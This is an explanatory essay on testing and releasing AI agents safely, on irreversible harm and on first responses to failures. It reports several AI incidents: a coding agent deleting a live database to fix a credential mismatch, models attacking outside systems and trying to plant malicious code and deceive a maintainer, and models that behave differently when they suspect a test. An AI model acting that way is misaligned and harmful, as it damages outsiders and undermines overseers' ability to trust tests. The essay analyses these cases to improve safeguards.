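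Parallel probes have a weakness in markets. Rival agents can see the prices of all four kettles, so a cut to kettle A may change how they price kettle D, making D an unfair comparison. Kurtz and Snowden accept more generally that every diagnostic in such situations is also an intervention. The owner could choose products with different rivals, or run the probes one after another and accept that the season may change between them. Parallel probing seems hard even for the method's supporters, since a note in the Cynefin guide criticizes the guide's own example slides for showing single probes.

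Some limits should not be open to experiment. In *Agentic AI Governance*, Stevens-Hall, who works for a company that sells this kind of software, wants people to amplify useful agent behaviour and dampen harmful behaviour as it develops, but to keep firm rules on authority and security. The owner can experiment with prices while keeping fixed rules on who may see customers' card details.

### Staged release and what each stage reveals

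Software engineers already have several ways to try a change before they rely on it:

| Practice | What happens | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent works on an isolated copy | Faults in its own actions | Real customers and rivals |
| Shadow running | The agent receives live data and logs what it would do, while the current system acts | How its choices differ on real cases | Reactions, because nobody sees its choices |
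| Canary release | The agent handles a small share of the real work | Real effects, including some reactions | Effects that appear only at full scale |
| A/B test | Comparable groups get the old and new versions | The size of the difference | Effects that spread between groups |
| Rehearsed rollback | Engineers restore the earlier version | What they can't restore | Harm outside their systems |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends offline tests, simulation, shadow running and a canary release, in that order, and a full release only after testing the monitoring and the rollback. Canary releases are unrelated to the planted mistakes, also called canaries, that test a reviewer's attention. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that a release can include an agent's prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as its code, so an owner who rewrites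 one sentence of the agent's instructions is also making a release.

The usual canary release works badly for prices. If the shop shows £38 to 1% of its customers, the rivals' agents will probably still see £40 and do nothing. The trial would then miss the reaction the owner most needs to learn about, and a price cut that looked profitable in the trial could start a price war once every customer saw it. The owner should instead change the public price of a few products.

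Shadow running has the same problem, but it is still useful beforehand. If the agent misreads a decimal point and would have priced a kettle at £3.80, the owner can find the error before selling any kettles at that price.

Rollback means restoring an earlier version, and it can be very fast when all the changes are in one place. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's actions as a group so that software can cancel them together. Its median rollback took about four milliseconds in 15 trials with scripted failures. But most agents make changes in several places. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the example of a task that edits local files, adds to a database, updates settings and calls a web service. The paper says researchers have studied coordinated rollback for several kinds of system separately, but not for a mix of systems changed by a single agent.

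Lonkar adds that restoring an agent's configuration doesn't reverse what the agent has done outside it. If the pricing agent has emailed 300 customers a half-price offer, the owner can restore yesterday's configuration in a second but can't unsend the emails. The owner can only compensate for them, perhaps by honouring the offer.

People can arrange some reversals in advance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that two users could let their agents make a deal on the condition that an independent party will reverse it if one agent turns out to have manipulated the other. It also warns that users may watch their agents less carefully if someone else bears the cost of undoing mistakes.

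### What a trial is worth

Suppose a change to the agent would gain the shop £100 with probability 0.7 and lose it £400 with probability 0.3. The expected value of releasing it fully is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −£50

Without a trial, the owner should therefore reject the change and get nothing. Now suppose they can first try it on 1% of the business, and that the trial reliably reveals whether the change is good. If it is bad, the trial loses 1% of £400, which is £4, and the owner withdraws it. If it is good, they release it and gain £100. The expected value is now

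0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 4 = £68.80

So the trial is worth about £69 more than rejecting the change and £119 more than releasing it untested. It adds this value without improving the change, by letting the owner take the gain and avoid most of the loss.

The owner doesn't need to know the odds well. If the change is good with probability p, trying it first is worth 100p − 4(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above about 4%. This is the best argument for probing in complex situations, where people often can't estimate the odds reliably. They still need a rough idea of how large the loss could be.

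The result depends on several other assumptions.

- **The trial reveals the truth.** If it misses 10% of bad changes and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, its value falls to about £50. Even if it never rejects a good change, it has to catch at least 42% of bad ones to be better than doing nothing.
- **The loss shrinks with the exposure.** If rivals start the same price war over a 1% trial as over a full release, a bad change costs £400 either way, and the expected value is −£50 again.
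- **Withdrawal ends the harm.** The £4 is the whole loss only if nothing continues after the owner stops.
- **A good result at 1% stays good at 100%.** A price cut may win customers only until rivals notice it.
- **The trial costs nothing to run and the delay does no harm.** If the owner spends more than £69 worth of time on it, they should simply reject the change.

A small business may also be unable to meet the first assumption with a 1% trial. Suppose a change raises the share of customers who complain from 2% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs roughly 2,000 customers, even if the comparison group is very large. At 1% exposure, the business would need about 200,000 customers in total, and even more to detect rare failures. A bank with millions of users can run this trial in an afternoon, but a small business might have to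 expose half its customers or settle for detecting only large effects.

### Do staged approaches beat fixed plans?

The largest recent example with AI agents comes from the bank Nubank, which has more than 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes ten versions of an agent that answers questions about bank card delivery. Nubank launched each version at 1% of traffic before widening it, having first used AI evaluators to weed out unpromising versions. A customer satisfaction score rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of customers who resolved their problem without human help rose by 29 points.

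These gains are impressive, but they are measured against an early agent that could only look up information and transfer customers to a person, and they don't show whether staged release works better than releasing each version to everyone. Gupta and colleagues also found that scores from testing before release closely tracked customer satisfaction afterwards, and they say this reduces the need for costly live experiments. If so, card delivery questions are closer to complicated than to complex, and Nubank needed live trials less than a shop whose rivals react to its changes would.

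Lonkar's simulation shows how a staged process can go wrong if it uses a bad measure. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns included ten possible changes, each with an even chance of being harmful. A harmful change lowered the true score by 0.10, but in one condition the evaluator scored it 0.25 too high, so it looked like an improvement of 0.15. A process that relied on the evaluator's scores accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. A process that first measured the evaluator's error on separate data accepted no harmful changes.

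Because of that caution, the careful process accepted only 66% of the good changes in that condition when it used 5,000 samples for each measurement. It needed 20,000 to accept them all. The simulation had no real agents and didn't test the limited release that Lonkar recommends as the next stage. Its results are still a good reason for the owner to check how they measure success before they trust a trial.

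Some evidence suggests that agents do better when they can undo their attempts. *STRATUS* (Chen, 2025) describes a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing systems, including one agent that undoes failed repairs. On two sets of test problems, the group succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier systems. The comparison was between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from undoing failed repairs.

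Older evidence comes from *The art of continuous change* (Brown and Eisenhardt, 1997), which studied computer firms in the mid-1990s. The three firms with the most successful sets of products all probed the future with cheap experiments, partnerships and regular strategy meetings. One of them, which the paper calls Midas, assigned five to ten developers to an experimental product, compared with 40 to a core product. Of the three least successful firms, two each bet on a single detailed plan and the third reacted to events as they came. One of the firms with a plan moved to a new technology too early and lost touch with its customers for a year.

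The comparison offers some evidence for probing because it includes both firms that planned and firms that only reacted. But the successful firms also gave people clearer responsibilities and managed the transition between products more carefully, so probing may not explain their success. Successful firms can also better afford experiments, so the success may have come first. Three middling firms ran their current projects much like the best firms but probed only weakly. This is slight evidence for probing, although those three firms also lacked the careful transitions.

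Ecologists have the longest experience of treating policy as an experiment. C. S. Holling, Carl Walters and others developed a method called adaptive management in the 1970s and 1980s. Managers of fisheries, forests or rivers state rival theories of how an ecosystem works, choose actions partly to learn which theory is right, and revise the policy as results come in. The US government has set duck-hunting rules this way since 1995. Each year, officials compare several models' predictions with a count of the ducks and give more weight to the more accurate models.

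This resembles what the shop's owner needs, because the managers also have to act before they understand the system. Showing that it works better than a fixed plan is hard, since nobody manages a second, identical population of ducks under fixed rules. Many projects also never reach an experiment. Walters complained in 1997 that most of the planning exercises he had joined had not led to a large experiment.

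Nobody appears to have run the most useful comparison, which would give similar agents to similar organisations, have some release changes in stages and others follow a fixed plan, and compare the harm and the cost. Policy trials don't fill this gap, because they usually test whether a particular policy works, not whether a government does better by trying policies in stages. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary releases are standard practice in software but, even for ordinary AI models, have received little formal study where the data keep shifting during the trial. Setting prices against rivals who learn is an extreme case of such shifting data.

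### Is a probe just an experiment?

"Probe" is arguably a new name for something people have always done. *Marketing and Discontinuous Innovation* (Lynn, Morone and Paulson, 1996) used the word seven years before Kurtz and Snowden's paper, to describe a "probe and learn" process behind products such as optical fibres and mobile phones. Engineers would recognise most of the procedure as a canary release with a rollback plan.

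The sceptic is mostly right, but Snowden adds a different attitude to failure and a preference for variety. In The Cynefin Company's *coherence and uncertainty*, he recommends running possibly contradictory experiments in parallel and expecting many of them to fail, which he thinks is better than a single bet on a forecast. An engineer who releases a new version to 1% of users usually hopes it will pass, while an owner who raises one price and cuts another knows that at least one of the ideas behind these changes is probably wrong, and has planned for that.

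That difference is useful, but the ordinary rules of evidence still apply to probes. A lucky fortnight of kettle sales is as misleading in a probe as in an experiment, so an owner who wants to rely on the result has to repeat the probe.

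## When probing misleads or does lasting harm

Repeating a probe protects the shop's owner from being misled by a lucky fortnight, but not from a probe that affects parts of the business it was never meant to touch or does damage that nobody can undo. Even a harmless probe can mislead if the agent or anyone else behaves differently during the trial than afterwards. People often discover these problems only during or after the trial.

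### Harm that escapes the trial

In the earlier example, trying a change on 1% of the business was worth £68.80, because a bad change lost £4 instead of £400. Now suppose a bad change can escape the trial with probability q, perhaps because the agent emails every customer instead of a few, and that an escape costs £40,000. The expected value becomes

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × [(1 − q) × 4 + q × 40,000] = 68.80 − 11,998.80q

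This falls to zero when q is about 0.57%, or one escape in about 174 bad changes. If q is higher, the owner would do better to reject the change without trying it.

Shrinking the trial from 1% of the business to 0.1% adds only about £1 to the trial's value, while cutting q from 0.6% to 0.3% adds £36. An owner with one day to spend on safety should therefore spend it on the boundary. Unfortunately, this is harder than setting the trial's size, which is easy, because q is very hard to know.

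In April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was working in the company's staging environment, where developers try changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem itself by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That one command took nine seconds and deleted the live database and all the backups on the volume. Botcrawl points out that Railway's documentation said wiping a volume deletes its backups, which most customers wouldn't expect.

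The early accounts of the damage turned out to be too gloomy. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described a 30-hour crisis, at the end of which Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. PocketOS ran on an old backup with large gaps. But by 27 April Railway had restored the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Railway has since extended a 48-hour delay to more deletions before they become final.

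The deletion turned out to be reversible, but nobody at PocketOS could count on that at the time, and the company had no working recovery plan of its own. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a less fortunate case, in which a production reportedly lost months of work. In Cynefin's terms, the PocketOS failure was complicated at most, since an engineer could have checked beforehand whether any credential the agent could reach also worked on the live system.

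UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which staff gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive one of its maintainers. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

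The agents reached the internet through access that AISI had deliberately given them to download tools, not by escaping from a sandbox. AISI had also asked for the developers' safety filters not to be applied, so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. It had judged these arrangements acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The boundary around AISI's internal systems held, but it did not protect the outside systems where the harm occurred. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

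About 8% of AISI's runs affected outsiders, roughly 14 times the break-even value of q. This rate isn't an estimate for a shop, because few businesses would switch off the filters and give their agent a hacking task. But a shop owner can also misjudge where a trial ends, since even AISI, which specializes in testing dangerous models, can do so.

People can also believe in a boundary that doesn't exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to its test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and it was online. OpenAI made a similar mistake about isolation before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

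People can test a boundary before they test the agent behind it. The shop's owner could use the agent's credentials to try to reach the live shop from the copy. That would have exposed the faults at PocketOS and in Anthropic's tests. It would not have helped at AISI, where the route was open on purpose and somebody had to decide to close it. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

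### Traps

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial which actions earn it a reward. Researchers commonly assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails if the environment contains a trap, which is a state or group of states that the agent can enter but not leave.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It can't tell from what it has already seen which is which. It can find out only by trying one, and then it can no longer change the outcome.

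A theorem from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, is harsher still. It concerns agents with a guarantee that they will eventually act as well as possible from wherever they then are, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never give up on an action for good, because it can't rule out that one more try would unlock the highest possible reward for ever. Suppose that some of these tries could destroy it, each with a probability of at least ε. Its chance of surviving n of them is then at most

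(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1%, the agent's chance of survival is 37% after 100 tries and less than 1% after 500. So the agent will almost certainly be destroyed unless it first loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation. The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-perfect rewards forever.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, since an agent stuck in a trap still counts as acting optimally because it has no better option left. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

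The theorem shows that "keep experimenting until you find the best policy" is a bad instruction for an agent that can take actions nobody can undo. It doesn't show that the shop's next price cut is dangerous, because the theorem is about an agent that has infinite time and rules nothing out, and the owner can leave some questions unanswered.

Even without a trap, experiments eventually stop being worthwhile. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and there is an even chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it should be 99% sure that the date will never come, and another try is worth at most 0.46.

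### Caution, mentors and waiting

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to avoid harms its designers never thought to list. The agent keeps many models of how the world might work and selects the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

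The shop's pricing shows what this means. Suppose the owner has three ideas about how rivals will respond to a cut:

| Rivals' response | Probability | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 60% | Gain of £200 |
| They match it | 30% | Gain of £10 |
| They start a price war | 10% | Loss of £1,000 |

The cut gains £23 on average, so an agent that goes by the average makes it. An agent that is 80% pessimistic also makes the cut, because it considers only the first two responses, which cover 90% of the probability, and the worse of those still gains £10. An agent that is 95% pessimistic has to include the price war, so it leaves the price alone.

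Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any event in a broad class, even if nobody has told it which events to avoid. An agent this cautious would learn very little by itself, so they give it a mentor, a person or trusted system that sometimes chooses the action instead. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask it to choose. However, the method requires far too much computation to run in full.

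The mentor acts directly rather than approving the agent's proposals. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may never stumble into a dangerous series of actions, because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but may also fail to recognise it as dangerous. The shop's owner would probably never think of deleting a storage volume to fix a login problem, but might well approve the deletion if an agent confidently requested it.

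Asking for help has limits too. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually unless it constantly asks its mentor for help. It can do better if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to agents that also pursue rewards, if what they learn in one state carries over to similar ones.

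The guarantee can tighten extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the agent's average shortfall behind its mentor shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million (2²²) times as many when n is 10. This is a worst case, and real agents may learn much faster. Pricing has a more basic problem, because no mentor knows how the rivals will respond.

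Economics has a related result. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that if developing a piece of land is irreversible and people will learn more about its value later, keeping it undeveloped has an extra value, called quasi-option value. The OECD explains that this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

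Suppose the shop can save £600 a year by deleting its old order database, but there is a 5% chance that the new one lacks records that would cost £10,000 to lose. Deleting it today has an expected value of 600 − 0.05 × 10,000 = £100. If any gap will show up within a month, the owner can wait that long, give up £50 of savings, and delete the old database only if no records are missing. Waiting raises the expected value to 0.95 × 550 = £522.50.

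This result doesn't always favour waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That holds for the database, because customers will ask about old orders anyway, but it mostly doesn't hold for prices. An owner who waits a year without changing a price will learn little about how rivals react, so a small, reversible cut may keep more options open than doing nothing.

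### Failures too rare for a trial to show

A trial can stay within its boundary, do no harm and still mislead, because a short run of successes is weak evidence about rare failures. If an agent fails in a proportion p of its actions, the chance of n actions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean trial. For large n, this rate is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

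After 300 trial actions without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 1%. At a large retailer, an agent might take 10,000 actions a day, so a 1% rate would mean 100 failures a day. To be similarly confident of no more than one failure a day, the retailer would need to see 30,000 actions without a failure. The agent would take that many in three days at full scale, but a trial on 1% of the business would take 300 days.

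For large price cuts the numbers are hopeless. An owner who makes four a year, all of them successful, can't rule out a failure rate of 53%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials, so this comes from the full formula.)

The rule also rests on two assumptions that can make the agent look more reliable than it is. The first is that somebody notices every failure. If the owner would catch only half of them, 300 apparently clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of about 2%. The second is that the trials are independent and resemble later work. In AISI's test, one agent left material online that later agents found and used, so the 122 runs were not all independent.

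Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how much work finding rare failures can take. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found the same four cases and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a reassuring but meaningless rate, because in most of the transcripts the model probably had no chance to fail this way.

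The owner can learn more by creating conditions that make failures likely than by waiting for failures to happen. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, and some of its agents wrongly believed that they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The owner could give the agent an unreachable sales target or a customer with a forged receipt in the copy of the shop, and repeat this a thousand times. Such tests are a good way to find out how an agent fails, but they can't reliably show how often it will, since nobody knows how often the conditions occur in real work. A limit such as the refund cap is therefore more useful than a clean record for rare and very expensive failures.

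### Effects that arrive late

AISI's agents acted against outsiders between 25 and 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the alert came from general security monitoring, not from anything designed to watch the test. Anthropic discovered the last of its four incidents in August, about seven months after it happened. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day will take 30,000 more during a three-day delay.

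Delay can also make a harmful change look good. Suppose a more generous refund policy gains the shop £50 every week of the year, but from the thirteenth week it also costs £150 a week because customers have learned to abuse it. A two-week trial would show a gain of £100, although the policy loses £3,400 over the full year.

People cope badly with such delays even when they know about them. The best-known evidence comes from the beer distribution game, which the management researcher John Sterman described in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and brewery. Each week they choose how much beer to order from the next player up the chain, and orders take about four weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed but not delivered costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week for the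 first four weeks and eight a week after that.

Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players. The average team's costs were $2,028, compared with $204 for a simple ordering rule. Stocks ran out, players placed larger and larger orders, and then far too much beer arrived. Afterwards most players blamed swings in customer demand that had never happened.

Three of the four players never saw what customers bought, which explains some of this. But they knew what they had ordered, and Sterman's analysis suggests they allowed for only about a third of the beer already on its way. If an owner is 20 kettles short and orders 20 every week until the first delivery comes four weeks later, they will have ordered 80. The same can happen with a probe. If a price cut takes a month to affect sales and the owner adjusts the price weekly, they will change it several times before they see what the first cut did.

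In *The Logic of Failure*, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner reports similar errors in larger simulations. In one, 12 people each had almost unlimited power over Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa, for ten simulated years. Most of them improved farming and medical care, the population grew faster than the food supply, and famine followed. In another, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. The more successful mayors asked more often why things happened and tested their guesses, while the others tended to treat theirs as fact.

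These were games, and the players had little practice at them, so experienced managers might do better. The Lohhausen result also supports probing, since the successful mayors did something like it. The experiments are evidence against a quick loop of acting, looking and adjusting when the effects are slow. The owner should first estimate how long the slowest important effect could take, then run the probe for longer than that without changing it.

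Handing the adjustments to an agent may not solve the problem. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine business. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, sometimes because it misread when a delivery would arrive. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is still worth testing whether they wait for slow effects. The owner can do this on a copy, because a delivery delay is easy to simulate.

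### When the agent recognises a test

Testing an agent in a sandbox avoids harm to outsiders, but the agent may behave differently elsewhere. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of all other cases. It will then misbehave in 2% of tests and five times as often in real work.

The best current evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's follow-up to its July incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded whether they attacked people who had nothing to do with the task. Mythos 5 attempted such an attack in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

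Part of this huge apparent improvement may be real, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting the test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as people intend, while the later models suspected this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

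Suspicion can also make a test look worse than real work would. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting from its tools were fabricated. It was correct, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet. (Attacking outsiders still broke its instructions.)

Mistaking the real world for a test is the more dangerous error. In July, Mythos 5 described the maintainer, a real person, as a simulated character. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the incident in simulation, with up to 16 added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had no part in the test. Mythos 5 carried on in every run they observed, even though it often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. They call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's bad arguments always favoured continuing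 with its task.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. An overseer therefore can't rely on asking an agent what it would do instead of testing it. If the shop's owner asks the agent whether it would ever email customers without permission, a sensible answer is only weak evidence of what it will do 200 steps into a difficult job.

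All these results come from cybersecurity challenges, where suspecting a simulation is reasonable, and the researchers relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. An agent that handles refunds may think about tests much less, but the owner can't assume so. Making the copy of the shop more realistic helps only until the agent notices another difference.

A trial on a small share of real work largely avoids the problem. If the customers and the money are real, the agent has no artificial setting to recognise, though it may still wrongly believe it is in one. This is a strong argument for live probes, and it leads to the most serious moral objection to them.

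### People who never agreed to take part

Live probes put people at risk without their consent. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no part in AISI's test. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to notify the affected users, but only afterwards. The car rental firms that depended on PocketOS had no say in which agent its developers used. In the shop, a customer who buys kettle C during the trial pays £42, up from £40 the week before.

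When the owner would otherwise release a change to everyone, trying it on 1% of customers first spares the other 99% if it turns out badly. But when the alternative is to do nothing, or to learn the same thing on a copy, the trial exposes customers to a risk they would not otherwise face. AISI's maintainer would have faced no risk from that test if the agents had had no internet access.

Another reply is that shops change their prices all the time without asking anyone, so it is odd to object only when the owner plans to learn from the result. In *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found that many people disapproved of a randomised comparison between two policies even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone. The reply is good for kettle prices, where both £40 and £42 are ordinary, but it fails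 if one arm of the trial is something nobody would accept as a policy, such as letting an untested agent contact strangers.

Asking everyone first is often impractical and can spoil the result, since customers who know about a price trial may wait for it to end. But the owner can tell people afterwards and compensate them. If the shop sells 60 of kettle C at the higher price, refunding the extra £2 on each costs £120. A general notice that the shop uses an AI agent and sometimes tests prices would cost nothing, but few customers would read it, so it could hardly be called consent.

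Compensation works for a £2 overcharge because the shop can fully repair the harm, but it doesn't work for leaked medical records or a tampered program that thousands of people have already installed. AISI's strongest defence is that its tests reveal dangers before the public meets them. This is true and valuable, but most of the people who benefit don't bear the risk. A safe probe should therefore have a worst outcome that the people who would suffer it can tolerate. A probe that could permanently harm an outsider fails that condition even if the owner would lose nothing.

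## Acting first in a chaotic situation

Some emergencies leave no time for even a quick probe, so Snowden and Boone advise leaders in a chaotic situation to act, then sense, then respond. In the shop's Saturday outage, the owner could close the checkout (act), see whether the double charges stop and what still works (sense), and then take orders by email while an engineer examines the payment system (respond).

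The first action in a chaotic situation has to be large enough to stop the harm, because limiting the damage comes before learning. People keep a probe small so that they can learn with little risk, but a small action may leave much of the harm in place. If the owner closed the checkout for a random half of customers, comparing the two halves might help to find the fault, but the customers who could still check out would keep paying twice.

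Weak evidence can be enough to justify a first action. Suppose closing the checkout for ten minutes costs the shop £60 in lost profit, while a real fault would cost it £2,000 in that time. If closing prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 3% (60 ÷ 2,000).

### Five first actions

When an AI agent runs the system, the owner has roughly five options:

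| First action | What people do | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop the agent from starting anything new | The stop reaches every copy of the agent, and half-finished work can wait |
| Cut permissions | Withdraw its keys, passwords or tools | Somebody knows every key it holds and can cancel them at once |
| Isolate | Disconnect the agent's system from the others | Somebody knows all the connections, and the rest of the shop can run without it |
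| Roll back | Restore an earlier version | The earlier version is safe with today's data and traffic |
| Hand over | Give a person control | The person is awake, has access and hasn't lost the skill |

It seems safer to pause an agent before cutting its permissions. An agent that loses a key while still running might treat the loss as a fault to repair, as the agent at PocketOS did with its mismatched credential.

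### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official report, describes how a fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 E-mini futures between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index, which fell by about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

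At 2:45:28, software at the exchange, CME, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades, as the financial education body IFM (2011) explains. CME had built the pause to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders. Many traders leave these orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and the sales can push the price down further and trigger more of them.

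The E-mini reached its lowest price of the day at that moment. After the pause, the selling eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The pause is a plausible cause of the recovery, and an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. But the timing doesn't prove it, because a pause that starts only after an extreme fall will often come near the bottom anyway.

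The original algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising. The market recovered without anyone stopping the program that had started the trouble, which suggests that the worst of the fall came from traders and programs reacting to each other.

The pause covered only one market. At about 2:45, buyers for individual shares also began to disappear, and the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. Regulators and exchanges then introduced a trial rule that stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price had moved 10% within five minutes. The committee also warned that five seconds might be too short when major news breaks, presumably because people need longer to work out what the news means.

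### Knight Capital in August 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes a software fault at the US broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. The fault ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute on average.

A technician had copied new trading code to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so the old function no longer stopped once an order was filled. From 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion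 of shares it didn't own.

Staff searched for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still carried the signal, so those servers began to run the old function too. If the eight servers handled equal shares of the orders, this raised the share handled wrongly from an eighth to all of them. The SEC doesn't say when staff made this change or how much of the loss it caused.

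Knight's staff could have known about the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them before the opening. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but they had no automatic halt and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

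### What makes a first action stabilising

Acting in chaos can make things worse, although some followers of the Cynefin framework consider any action appropriate. This happened at Knight, where staff removed recent code. That is a standard first response to a software fault, but it works only if the recent code is the cause and the earlier version is safe, and neither was true at Knight.

Disconnecting the trading system would have stopped the losses from growing whether the fault lay in the new code, the old code or somewhere else. Stabilising actions like this mostly reduce what a system can do, and people can take them without knowing what caused the fault. Harmful actions tend to change how the system behaves based on a guess. People also need to know the effects of the stabilising action itself. Disconnecting a broker, for example, leaves customers' orders unfilled, which is a bad but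 familiar outcome.

How long a stop should last depends on what keeps the harm going. A five-second pause would not have helped Knight, because the eighth server would have resumed where it left off. It suited the flash crash because selling was causing more selling, and a short break gave buyers a chance to return.

Software can get into similar loops. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a hotel booking service repeats a request up to 30 times if it gets no answer within 50 milliseconds. A brief slowdown makes requests time out, and the repeats keep the service overloaded after the slowdown ends. With 3,000 new requests a second, the service could receive up to 93,000 attempts a second. By then, removing the original cause doesn't help, but turning customers away for a few minutes probably would.

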